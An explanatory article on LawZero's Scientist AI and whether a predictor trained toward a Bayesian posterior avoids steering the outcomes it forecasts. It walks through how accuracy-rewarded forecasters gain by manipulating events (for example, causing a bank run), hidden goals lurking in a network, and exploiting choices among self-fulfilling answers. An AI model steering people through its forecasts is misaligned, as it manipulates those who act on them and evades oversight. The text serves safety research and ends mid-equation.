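# Whether a Scientist AI that estimates Bayesian posteriors avoids steering the outcomes it predicts

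## The Scientist AI, posterior probabilities and forecasts that change outcomes

The Scientist AI is a design for an AI that estimates how probable statements are and has no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, is developing it with colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025. Its central component is a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a question, such as whether a drug will work against a lung disease, and returns a probability.

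The design responds to a worry about how developers train today's language models. The models first learn to imitate human text, and then developers reward them for answers that people approve of. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that both steps can produce goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified, which they call implicit agency. People write with purposes, so a model that imitates them well may pick up those purposes. Approval is an effect that an answer has on its reader, so rewarding approval rewards the model for affecting people.

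A system that only outputs probabilities can still affect the world through its forecasts, because people act on them. For example, if a forecast that a bank will fail is widely believed, depositors may withdraw their money and empty the bank. This raises the question of whether training could teach the system to use its forecasts to steer outcomes.

### Bayes' rule and the posterior

Suppose that 100 of a country's 1,000 banks are insolvent, and someone asks about one bank in particular. With nothing else to go on, the probability that it is insolvent is 10 percent. That starting figure is the *prior*. Now the bank files its accounts late. Past records show that 60 percent of insolvent banks file late and 10 percent of sound ones do. Among the 1,000 banks, then, 60 insolvent ones and 90 sound ones file late. Of those 150 late filers 60 are insolvent, so the probability for this bank rises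 to 40 percent. The updated figure is the *posterior*, and Bayes' rule is the general recipe for getting from the one to the other:

$$P(\text{insolvent} \mid \text{late}) = \frac{P(\text{late} \mid \text{insolvent}) \times P(\text{insolvent})}{P(\text{late})} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.15} = 0.4$$

The vertical bar reads "given". Nothing in the formula refers to what happens after somebody reads the answer. The prior and the evidence fix the 40 percent between them, and a wish about the bank's future has no place to enter, unless someone has built it into the prior or into the choice of evidence. (Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has, and leave deliberate tampering of that kind outside their analysis.)

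The Scientist AI applies the same rule on a vastly larger scale. In place of two hypotheses about a bank there is an enormous class of *causal models*, each one a description of the mechanisms that produce events. The prior, written $P_0$, spreads its weight broadly over them, for example by favouring models with shorter descriptions. The training data are a fixed set of $n$ records, $D_n$, and the posterior is the prior updated on all of them:

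$$P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$$

The posterior probability $P_n(y \mid x)$ of a statement $y$ in a context $x$ is an average over every model still in contention, with each model weighted by how well it explains the records. No computer can carry out that sum, so developers train a network called the Predictor, written $Q$, to make $Q(y \mid x)$ approximate $P_n(y \mid x)$.

The Predictor's answer can be wrong in two ways. The posterior itself can be far from the truth because the data are thin or the prior is bad; for example, the late-filing bank may be perfectly sound. The network's estimate can also differ from the posterior, as when it returns 43 percent where exact arithmetic would give 40. More computing power reduces only the second error. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, because Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean that its outputs follow the prior, the data and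 the model class, with no influence from a preference about what the answer will bring about.

The second gap matters most for what follows, because a property proved for the exact posterior does not automatically hold for a network that only approximates it. The paper leaves measuring how close the approximation is to future work.

### From raw text to a published forecast

The first of the design's three stages, which LawZero calls *contextualization*, processes the training data. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for it. People write to persuade, entertain or coordinate, so a network trained on raw text learns how people pursue goals through language. Text is also often false, and a network that treats every assertion as fact will repeat errors that were stated confidently.

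Contextualization records each claim as a statement that someone made, so the record is true whether or not the claim is. If a newspaper prints that a bank is insolvent, the dataset gains the entry "this newspaper stated on this date that the bank is insolvent" rather than "the bank is insolvent". The insolvency remains a hypothesis, and the Predictor has to assign it a probability given everything else in the data, including how reliable the newspaper has been. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would start to repeat them, while a model trained on contextualized data would get better at predicting the people who make such claims, without necessarily assigning a higher probability to a flat Earth.

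Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements may enter the dataset as plain facts. Nearly everything else enters as an attributed claim. A network that sees mostly attributed claims might learn only what people would say and be of no use for estimating what is true. The design tries to prevent this by requiring, during training, that the candidate explanations for why someone made a claim include the possibility that the claim is true. The network therefore has to practise estimating whether claims are true as well as predicting what people say.

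The second stage is the Predictor, which is trained from random weights because an existing language model would carry over habits it learned by imitation. The Predictor can return a probability directly, or it can work with a second network, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements that might bear on the question. The Predictor then assigns probabilities to those statements, and the system averages over them. (The March 2026 overview calls the Predictor the estimator and the Explainer the generator.) The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, which rules out at least the simplest kind of plan that spans many answers.

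The last component is the *scaffold*, the explicit code around the Predictor that decides what to publish. It includes a guardrail that, before releasing an answer, queries the Predictor on how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm compared with staying silent. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the guardrail withholds the answer. The published forecast can therefore differ from the Predictor's raw output, or not appear at all. The scaffold may take consequences into account, and it also chooses among forecasts when several would each be correct once published. Under the proposal, any such choice should be made in code that people can read and audit, not in a network's weights.

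### What exists so far

Bengio and colleagues first proposed the Scientist AI in February 2025, in a long paper on the risks of superintelligent agents. Fornasiere and colleagues published a non-technical overview in March 2026. LawZero announced the formal paper on 2 July, and a later copy is dated 14 July. The formal paper contains the definitions and proofs, and most of the argument about steering depends on it.

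All of this is still a research programme. The formal paper is theoretical and specifies contextualization as a list of requirements, without a finished algorithm. It does not test empirically whether current training procedures can meet the design's demands, and it lists tests of contextualization, calibrated caution and its assumptions about language as future work. It cites one early implementation, a 2022 method by Tristan Deleu and colleagues for learning an approximate posterior over causal graphs. That method is related to one component of the design, but it is far from a predictor that handles open-ended questions in natural language.

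Fornasiere and colleagues described the work in March as under way, with LawZero evaluating components one at a time. On 27 July LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing from the chip maker NVIDIA and described it as essential to training and evaluating core components at scale, which suggests that the large runs had not yet happened. The most recent account, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, is a promotional book excerpt dated November 2026, so it deserves some caution. It reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and that the Scientist AI will first be used to monitor other companies' AI systems and block actions that look too risky. For now, the argument that the system will not steer outcomes is based on its specification, and nobody can yet check it against the behaviour of a finished system.

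### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A *performative forecast* is one whose publication changes the probability of the event it predicts. Most forecasts have little or no such effect. For example, forecasting rain doesn't change whether it rains.

Forecasts about banks, by contrast, can be *self-fulfilling*. Suppose all the depositors at a sound bank follow a trusted forecaster. If the forecaster publishes a 2 percent chance of failure, they leave their money in and the true chance is 2 percent. If the forecaster publishes 90 percent, they rush to withdraw it, the bank cannot pay everyone at once, and the true chance is 90 percent. Traffic forecasts are often *self-defeating*. Suppose a radio station gives a 90 percent chance of a jam on a bridge. Enough drivers leave early or take another route that the chance drops to 20 percent. Had the station given 10 percent, everyone would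 have taken the bridge and the chance would have been 80 percent.

The *response function* $f(q)$ is the probability of the event if the forecaster publishes $q$. It is flat for rain, rises with $q$ for the bank, and falls with $q$ for the bridge. A published forecast is correct when $q = f(q)$, which is called a fixed point. The bank has at least two fixed points, 2 percent and 90 percent. Studying its loan book can't show which to announce, because the announcement itself determines which is correct. The bank will probably survive if the forecaster publishes 2 percent and fail if the forecaster publishes 90 percent. A forecaster who cares only about being correct has no reason so far to prefer either, so we still need to explain what decides between them.

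Social scientists have long worried about this. The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the self-fulfilling prophecy in a 1948 essay, and his leading example was a sound bank that fails because of a rumour that it is insolvent. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether a public forecast can ever be correct if people react to it. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election polls, which may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. They concluded that such a forecast can be correct under fairly mild conditions. If the public's reaction changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes, then at least one forecast, and possibly more, will come true after people have reacted to it. In the bridge example, such a forecast lies somewhere between 10 and 90 percent. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt brought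 the subject into machine learning in 2020 under the name *performative prediction*, with attention to models whose deployment alters the data that developers later train them on. Fornasiere and colleagues see the same phenomenon elsewhere, including in reflexivity in economics and Goodhart's law in policy.

### A reason to steer, and steering without one

In this section, an AI *steers* if its published forecasts push events towards one outcome and away from another. We can ask whether anything in the Scientist AI's training gives it a reason to steer, and whether it steers even without such a reason.

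Suppose an analyst who has bet on a bank's collapse publishes a 40 percent chance of insolvency, and a simple program that applies Bayes' rule to the bank's late accounts prints the same figure. Depositors who see either forecast may panic, and the resulting run would be equally bad for the bank. But if the analyst had bet on the bank's survival, the published number might well have been lower, while the program would still have printed 40 percent. An incentive is this kind of dependence, in which the forecast depends on what the forecaster stands to gain from the result. *Consequence invariance*, the formal condition on which Bengio and colleagues rely, is an attempt to state the absence of this dependence mathematically.

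A system can have no incentive to steer and still have large effects on the outcomes it predicts. It might even push them repeatedly in one direction, because its errors happen to fall that way or because of which of several correct forecasts gets published. A proof that the system has no incentive to steer does not rule out these effects.

A Predictor that ignored its own influence would make systematic mistakes about banks and bridges, so LawZero wants it to take that influence into account. Fornasiere and colleagues concede that a forecaster that does this may have an incentive to choose outputs that make its estimates come true. The usual ways of rewarding accuracy can create that incentive, because they reward forecasts that match events regardless of how the match came about. The overview proposes asking only conditional questions during training, of the form "What would the probability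 of the event be if the published answer were $q$?" Getting accurate answers to such questions remains an open problem, according to the overview.

LawZero describes the whole argument as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". It covers hidden goals that arise inside the Predictor, but not human misuse or honest mistakes. Training moves the Predictor towards a posterior on fixed data and never rewards it for the downstream effects of publishing its forecasts, so, Bengio and colleagues write, "it is given no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about". They call such a Predictor *disinterested*. Their introduction on LawZero's site makes the slightly stronger claim that the Predictor "has no stake" in those outcomes. The first wording describes what the Predictor is given in training, while the second describes the trained network, and Bengio and colleagues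 need an argument to get from one to the other.

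## How rewarding accuracy gives a forecaster a reason to steer

If someone pays the sound bank's forecaster for accuracy, the two correct forecasts, 2 percent and 90 percent, earn different amounts, so the forecaster will publish the one that earns more.

### Why scoring rules reward honesty about the weather

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950, for weather forecasts. Let $q$ be the forecast probability, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier loss is $(q-y)^2$, and lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70 percent chance gets a loss of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

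The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores −0.36 if it rains and −1.20 if it doesn't. One who calls rain impossible scores minus infinity if it rains. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this score is the usual training loss of language models with the sign reversed, so developers use it on a huge scale.

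Both rules are *strictly proper*. By the definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give, a rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she really believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For the Brier rule the proof takes one line. If the event has probability $p$, the expected loss is

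$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term is the forecaster's error. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it falls from 0.25 for a coin flip to zero as the event becomes certain to happen or certain not to. A weather forecaster can change only the first term, and she brings it to zero by reporting $q = p$.

By the 1970s, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), such rules had become a principled way to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology. They came with a condition. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, find it spelled out in a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, who assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying could influence the event. Without that assumption, the fixed $p$ becomes the response function $f(q)$,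 and the expected loss becomes

$$L(q) = \big(q-f(q)\big)^2 + f(q)\big(1-f(q)\big)$$

The proof fails because the second term now also depends on the forecast. The forecaster can lower that term by pushing the event towards certainty, and it does better overall whenever this reduction is larger than the error it adds to the first term.

Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule doesn't remove the incentive to steer. Oesterheld and colleagues rely on a theorem of Gneiting and Raftery, which shows that under every such rule an honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of $p$. A strictly convex function can't be constant, so some probabilities always give a higher expected score than others.

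A forecast is called *performatively optimal* if it has the best expected score after accounting for its own effect on the event. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) introduced the term.

### A shop and a bank

Suppose a newspaper forecasts the chance that a small shop will close this year. Some suppliers read the forecast and stop giving the shop credit, so a higher forecast makes closure more likely. If the paper publishes 0 percent, the chance of closure is 20 percent, and it rises by 4 percentage points for every 10 points added to the forecast. A forecast of $q$ therefore leads to a chance of $f(q) = 0.2 + 0.4q$, and the only correct forecast is one third.

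With this response function the expected Brier loss simplifies to

$$L(q) = 0.2 + 0.2q^2$$

This is smallest at $q = 0$. A newspaper that wants the best score will therefore announce that the shop is certain to survive, although the shop then has a 20 percent chance of closing. The false forecast is good for the shop, which would have had a 33 percent chance of closing under the correct one, but bad for any supplier who believes it.

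The logarithmic rule sets an unlimited penalty for forecasting a zero chance of something that then happens, so the paper would tell a milder lie. It would publish a chance of about 18 percent, while the true chance would be about 27 percent.

Suppose depositors at a struggling bank stay if the published chance of failure is below 50 percent and run if it is 50 percent or more. The bank fails with probability 0.3 if they stay and 0.95 if they run. Either forecast, 0.3 or 0.95, would be correct once published. The table splits the expected Brier loss of each forecast into its two terms.

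| Published forecast | Resulting probability | Error | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Shop, 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.200 |
| Bank, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.210 |
| Bank, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |

A forecaster rewarded for accuracy predicts a run on the bank and thereby causes it, which more than triples the bank's chance of failing. Yet the forecaster never says anything false. Across many such banks, 95 percent of those it predicted runs on would fail, just as it had forecast. A good record of accuracy is therefore no evidence that a forecaster hasn't influenced the outcomes.

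The reward favors whichever outcome is easier to predict, and whether that outcome is good or disastrous depends on the case. For the sound bank, the expected loss is about 0.02 at the 2 percent forecast and 0.09 at the 90 percent forecast, so the same forecaster would reassure depositors.

Oesterheld and colleagues give their own bank example, in which exaggeration and steering occur together. Their response function is a smooth curve on which forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are correct. Under the Brier rule, the best report is 100 percent, at which the actual chance of a run is 94.6 percent.

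### How far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues show that such cases are typical. Their first result is that for every strictly proper scoring rule and every forecast strictly between 0 and 100 percent, there is a response function for which that forecast is the only correct one but another forecast scores better.

The proof starts from an extreme case in which every forecast makes itself true, $f(q) = q$. All forecasts are then correct, but the Brier rule gives a higher expected score to 90 percent than to 60 percent because the event is more predictable at 90 percent. If the public's reaction is slightly weaker, 60 percent can become the only correct forecast. The 90 percent forecast is then slightly wrong, but its advantage shrinks smoothly as the reaction weakens, so it still scores higher when the change is small enough.

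A second result concerns response functions drawn at random. If they are smooth, and the draw doesn't favour particular values or slopes, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 100 percent is both correct and best-scoring. For the Brier rule a little calculus shows why. At a best-scoring forecast in that range, the slope of $L(q)$ must be zero, which gives

$$q - f(q) = f'(q)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

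where $f'(q)$ is how steeply the event's probability responds to the forecast. The error on the left disappears only if the response is flat at that point or the forecast happens to be 50 percent. (The struggling bank gets an honest forecast because its response is flat on each side of the threshold.) When the response slopes upward, the forecaster exaggerates, understating chances below 50 percent and overstating chances above it.

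The same reasoning limits the damage. Let $\lambda$ be the steepest slope of the response function. For a yes-or-no event, their bounds for the Brier rule come to

$$|q - f(q)| \le \lambda\left|q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right| \qquad\text{and}\qquad |q - q^*| \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\left|q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

where $q^*$ is the correct forecast and the second bound requires $\lambda < 1$. The shop has a slope of 0.4, so the newspaper can be wrong by at most 20 points and can land at most 33 points from the correct forecast. Its best-scoring report of zero reaches both limits exactly. If the slope were 0.1, the error could not exceed 5 points. A forecaster with little influence therefore has little to gain by lying, which is some comfort for forecasts that few people act on. For strong reactions, with slopes of 1 or more, no comparable bound on the distance from a correct forecast exists.

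To study cases with more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear response functions over five outcomes and found the best Brier forecast for 948 of them (the other runs took too long). The average straight-line distance between the forecast and the resulting probabilities, across all five outcomes, was 0.10, and in a quarter of cases it exceeded 0.138. Because these are toy worlds, the figures are little guide to how strongly real audiences react, but they do suggest that errors of this size can occur without a contrived example.

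### Changing the stakes

For yes-or-no events, another proper scoring rule can in theory give less weight to predictability than the Brier rule does. Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep the error as small as one likes, provided there is a known limit on how steeply the event's probability responds to the forecast.

The rules limit the error by making the penalty for a misreport grow exponentially with the forecast. With a slope of at most 0.4, holding the error to one percentage point requires penalizing a small misreport nearly 800 times as heavily at 67 percent as at 50 percent. A person paid this way might have millions of dollars at stake on one question and a few cents on another, and a network trained this way might hardly learn to forecast events near 50 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that limits the error this tightly has this problem. With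 three or more outcomes, the approach fails because some error remains under any proper rule, and that error grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence.

Even where the rule works, it only makes the forecast approximately correct. Some correct forecasts still score better than others, so the forecaster prefers them. The exponential rule just described gives the highest correct forecast the best score, so it would still reward announcing the bank run. A mirror-image rule would favor the lowest. To choose between the rules, the designer would have to know beforehand which outcome was good.

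Another idea is to fine the forecaster for misreporting. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models an event with an underlying probability $p$ that drifts part of the way towards the published forecast. The shop fits this model, with $p$ equal to one third and a drift of 40 percent of the way. An audit then catches the forecaster with a probability that is zero if the report is exactly $p$ and rises as the report moves away from $p$.

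Chan proves that under any strictly proper rule, no fine is large enough to make honesty the best policy unless $p$ is 0, 50 or 100 percent. For a very small lie, the gain from shifting the event is proportional to the size of the lie, while the expected fine is roughly proportional to its square, so some small lie is always worth telling. Suppose the newspaper's chance of being caught equals the square of its misreport. With a fine of 1, as large as the worst possible Brier loss, its best forecast for the shop moves from 0 to 28 percent. With a fine of 10 it reaches 32.7 percent, still short of the correct 33.3. Large fines shrink the lie, and for many purposes that might be enough.

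Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee instead of rewarding accuracy, while keeping the same audit. The report then affects only the expected fine, which is lowest when the forecaster is honest. But the auditor has to judge how far the report was from $p$, and anyone who can do that has little need for the forecaster. Chan acknowledges that the audit assumes knowledge of $p$ and that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

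A forecast can also pass the audit's standard of honesty even though publishing it made it wrong. In Chan's other model, a near-certain forecast makes the event less certain, as when a candidate's supporters read that victory is assured and stay at home. If the candidate has an 80 percent chance and the forecaster publishes 80 percent, the chance drops to 69 percent.

### Asking for a forecast for each possible decision

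Forecasts often affect events because somebody acts on them. A decision maker could ask for a separate forecast for each possible action. For example, a bank regulator could ask how likely a bank is to survive if the regulator lends it money, and how likely if the regulator arranges a merger. If the forecasts affect the bank only through the regulator's choice, then the probability that the bank survives, given a particular choice, doesn't depend on the forecasts. Boeken and colleagues show that in this situation a correct set of forecasts always exists, even for events where publishing any single forecast would make that forecast wrong.

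Scoring them brings the incentive back in another place. Suppose the bank has a 50 percent chance of survival with the loan and 25 percent with the merger, and the regulator picks the action with the better forecast. An honest forecaster sees the loan chosen and expects a Brier loss of 0.25, the worst an honest forecaster can face. If it claims instead that the loan gives only a 20 percent chance, the regulator chooses the merger, and the forecaster's expected loss drops to 0.1875. Nobody discovers the lie, because the loan never happens. (The numbers come from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who proved a more general version of the problem.)

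Boeken and colleagues prove that if nothing is known about how the forecasts sway the decision, no ordinary scoring rule can guarantee correct forecasts, even for the action that is taken. The theorem assumes only that some distributions are easier to forecast than others (Boeken, 2026, *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*).

They offer two ways round it. One is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision maker, an idea from earlier work by Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. The forecaster then does best when the regulator chooses well. Boeken and colleagues add a reward for accuracy, small enough not to change which action the forecaster favours, so that its forecast for the chosen action is also correct. The regulator has to know the smallest difference in value between any two actions to set the size of this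 reward. More seriously, the regulator has to specify what counts as a good result, and the method deliberately gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, so it is hardly a solution for a system that is supposed to have none.

The other proposal is to penalize the forecaster only for the error term by subtracting the part of the loss that comes from unpredictability. This addresses the step where the proof failed. For the shop, the loss becomes $(q - f(q))^2$, which is zero only at the correct forecast of one third. For the struggling bank, it is zero at both 0.3 and 0.95, so the forecaster no longer has a reason to prefer the run, but it has no reason to avoid it either.

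Unpredictability is hard to measure because the method needs at least two observed outcomes, under the same forecast, for every action taken. A regulator could collect these for routine decisions about thousands of similar loans, but not for the failure of a particular bank, which happens only once.

Yiling Chen and colleagues suggested in 2011 that the decision maker pick actions partly at random and weight the scores to compensate. The forecaster then expects its best score when it predicts honestly about every action. But the decision maker must take every action some of the time, including the disastrous ones.

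### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gets rid of the unpredictability term without having to estimate it. Two or more forecasters answer the same questions, and each receives its own score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters and the Brier rule, the difference between their expected losses is

$$\big[(q_1-p)^2 + p(1-p)\big] - \big[(q_2-p)^2 + p(1-p)\big] = (q_1-p)^2 - (q_2-p)^2$$

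The unpredictability term cancels because both forecasters face the same event. Making that event easier to predict helps both equally, so neither gains an advantage over the other.

The regulator also needs a rule for when the forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main version, it believes the most favourable forecast for each action. Suppose both forecasters claim that the loan gives the bank a 20 percent chance. If either switches to the true 50 percent, the regulator chooses the loan and the honest forecaster beats its rival by 0.09. A forecaster that exaggerates also loses. If it claims a 60 percent chance with the merger, the regulator chooses the merger, and the other forecaster wins by having reported the true 25 percent.

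A set of reports is an equilibrium if no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the regulator takes the action it would have chosen if it knew the truth, and all forecasts for that action are correct, though forecasts for rejected actions can be somewhat wrong. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all forecasters alike and all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, and concludes that an incentive for honesty is highly unlikely to arise by accident.

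The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. They don't cover a forecaster with private information, which Hudson lists as the main theoretical gap. The scheme also needs a decision maker who sticks to the rule and a list of actions that specifies every important detail. If "a loan" could mean ten million dollars or a hundred million, a forecast might still influence the amount. The scheme fits the bank run less well, because thousands of depositors act on the forecast and none of them has agreed to any rule for using it.

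Hudson tested the idea in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Training normally ignores how a forecast affects the decision, so Hudson made the network's updates account for that effect, which rewarded manipulation. Networks trained on an ordinary accuracy score got better at predicting the outcome of the chosen action but worse at predicting outcomes across all the actions, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving.

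A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Training each one against an exact copy of itself reduced the manipulation about as fast as removing the decision's influence from the updates, which Hudson compares to training on historical data alone. Having two slightly different predictions from the same network compete reduced it faster. Of these approaches, training on historical data is closest to the fixed dataset that Bengio and colleagues specify for the Predictor.

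## Why training towards a posterior removes that reward

The forecasters who gained by steering were all scored after people had reacted to their forecasts. The Scientist AI's developers would instead finish collecting the training data before the Predictor publishes anything, and would compute its loss only from the prior and those data.

Bengio and colleagues spread their argument over several requirements and remarks. Put together, it runs as follows:

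1. The prior and a fixed dataset determine the training target, which is the posterior.
2. The training loss is zero if the Predictor gives the posterior probability for every question, and positive otherwise.
3. The results of publishing a forecast never affect the loss, the updates to the network or the choice of which saved version to keep.
4. The trained Predictor is close to the target.
5. Therefore training never rewards the Predictor for steering, and the resulting Predictor answers much as the posterior would, with no preference about outcomes.

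If training left the Predictor far from the posterior, the claim about rewards would still hold, but the claim about the trained network would not.

### A target that forecasts can't move

Suppose the developers close the dataset in January, the system publishes a forecast about a bank in March, and the bank fails in April. The failure isn't in the dataset, so it can't change the posterior $P_n$ that the developers trained the Predictor to match. Bengio and colleagues make this point in Remark 3.31. They treat everything that follows from publishing a forecast as a future event, which the Predictor can be right or wrong about but which never feeds back into the same training run. They also consider only causal models in which the published forecasts have no influence on which records entered the dataset. (A later run can add the April failure to its records, and that run then has a different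 target.)

According to Remark 3.35, the posterior is honest because its answer to a question is whatever probability the prior and the data imply, and nobody chose that answer for its effect. A human analyst, by contrast, first forms a belief and then decides what to tell clients, which leaves room for strategy.

A hidden agenda could still enter through the hypotheses that the prior covers. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) consider theories that explain the data but also contain hidden goals. The data alone can't rule out such a theory if it fits them as well as other theories do. The paper's main defence is a prior that favours short theories. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior probability, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024, and Bengio and colleagues expect an elaborate plan to need many more than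 ten. They also expect the added instructions to make the theory fit the data less well. They call for more research on this threat. The prior's penalty is clearly weaker against a simple bias that takes only a few bits to describe.

### One correct answer to each question

The loss, written $J$, measures how far the Predictor is from its target. Requirement 3.34 demands that

$$J(P_n) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad J(Q) > 0 \ \text{ for every } Q \neq P_n$$

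This may look impossible to meet, since nobody can compute the posterior over all causal models. But a loss can have its minimum at the posterior without anyone knowing the posterior in advance. For the bank that filed its accounts late, the prior times the likelihood is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for insolvency and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for soundness. These numbers don't add up to 1, but they already stand in the same ratio as the two posterior probabilities. One suitable loss is therefore

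$$J(Q) = \left(\ln\frac{Q(\text{insolvent})}{Q(\text{sound})} - \ln\frac{0.06}{0.09}\right)^2$$

A network that gives each hypothesis 50 percent has a loss of 0.16. Only the posterior, which gives insolvency 40 percent, has a loss of zero. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed training the system with generative flow networks, which also use the prior times the likelihood. The formal paper lists the properties the loss must have but doesn't specify a particular formula.

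Under a loss of this kind, the Predictor does no better when events are easier to predict. The struggling bank fails with probability 0.3 if depositors stay and 0.95 if a forecast of 50 percent or more makes them run. Developers can ask the Predictor how likely failure is if the system publishes 30 percent, and how likely it is if the system publishes 95 percent. If the posterior matches these probabilities, the correct answers are 30 and 95 percent, and a Predictor that gives them has zero loss on both questions. A forecaster under the Brier rule, however, would score better on average by publishing 95 percent and causing the bank run.

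The method Boeken and colleagues proposed for removing the same advantage needs repeated outcomes, which a single bank can't provide. The Scientist AI avoids the problem because its loss compares the Predictor's output with a posterior, never with what actually happens to the bank. However, this requires its developers to approximate a posterior over an enormous class of theories.

The 2025 proposal relies heavily on each question having a single correct answer. If several answers were equally good, Bengio and colleagues argue, a hidden agent inside the network could pick among them to influence events, and training would never penalize the choice. One way they identify this could happen is through a question whose condition has zero probability. A conditional probability is the probability that the event and the condition are both true, divided by the probability of the condition. If someone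 asks how likely a bank is to survive given that it closed for good on Monday and also traded normally all week, both numbers are zero. Zero divided by zero has no definite value, so any answer would satisfy the training objective.

Very unlikely conditions cause a milder version of the same problem. If the condition has a probability of one in a billion, an error of half a billionth in the numerator of the conditional probability changes the answer by 50 percentage points. The proposed remedy is for the system to reject questions whose condition is contradictory or extremely improbable, especially if harm could result.

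Even a consistent question can leave the system a choice of answers, however. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, when investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 percent would each be accurate if announced. The system's choice among them therefore helps determine her chance of success, and her question gives it no basis for choosing. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to exploit whatever rule it uses to choose. He proposes that the system instead report a set of probabilities that is fully determined by a rule fixed in advance.

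This objection limits what the posterior's uniqueness can show. The posterior gives a single probability of success if the system announces 80 percent, and a single probability if it announces 10 percent, but it doesn't determine which forecast to announce. Bengio and colleagues accept this and leave the choice to the scaffold. The argument about training can therefore establish at most that the Predictor has no reason to prefer any one of the three forecasts, and whoever writes the scaffold still has to justify picking one.

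In 2025 they had suggested a different solution, asking for forecasts on the assumption that the answer has no effect on the world, for example because someone deletes it at once. Heitzig objects that anyone who reads the answer knows that the assumption is false. Suppose the chance of a traffic jam on the bridge is 80 percent if drivers hear no forecast. That figure correctly answers the hypothetical question, but it becomes wrong once a radio station broadcasts it and drivers take another route. The question in the 2026 paper is what will happen if the system publishes a given forecast. This avoids Heitzig's objection but brings back the choice among self-fulfilling answers.

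### Keeping the results of publication out of training

Requirement 3.36 forbids developers from using the consequences of publishing an answer as a training signal, whether those consequences happened, a model predicts them, or someone merely wants them. For example, developers may penalize the Predictor for assigning a bank failure a probability that differs from the posterior, but not because publishing its forecast would cause the failure.

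The ban applies to the loss, the *update rule* (the procedure that turns the loss into changes to the network), and the choice of *checkpoint* (a saved copy of the network from some point in training). Developers often save many checkpoints and keep the one that does best on a test. If the test measured the accuracy of published forecasts, they would tend to keep a checkpoint whose forecasts had made events easier to predict, even though the loss never depended on those events. Bengio and colleagues therefore allow only tests on the fixed data.

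Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, point out that the Predictor can foresee the effects of an action, but that training does not reward it for causing them. They conclude that the design removes the Predictor's incentives to manipulate people. Their argument also needs the premise that the trained network is close to the posterior, because it draws a conclusion about the network from a fact about its training.

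The 2025 proposal contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to collect rewards. Such an agent can raise its reward by changing its surroundings. The Predictor's training changes only the network's weights, and those changes can't alter a static dataset.

### How it can learn about the future

The dataset contains no record of what will happen after the system publishes its next forecast, so the Predictor has to infer this from past events. Requirement 3.32 makes that possible by requiring past and future events to share the same causal mechanisms. For example, if the records show how depositors reacted to newspaper warnings about other banks, the same mechanism can predict how they will react to a warning next year. This assumption seems reasonable for newspaper warnings, but it is a bigger one for warnings from the Scientist AI, since no depositor in the first dataset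 has read one.

Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing the loss into two parts:

$$J(Q) = J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}};\, D_n) + J_{\text{future}}(Q_{\text{future}};\, \mathrm{sg}(Q_{\text{past}}))$$

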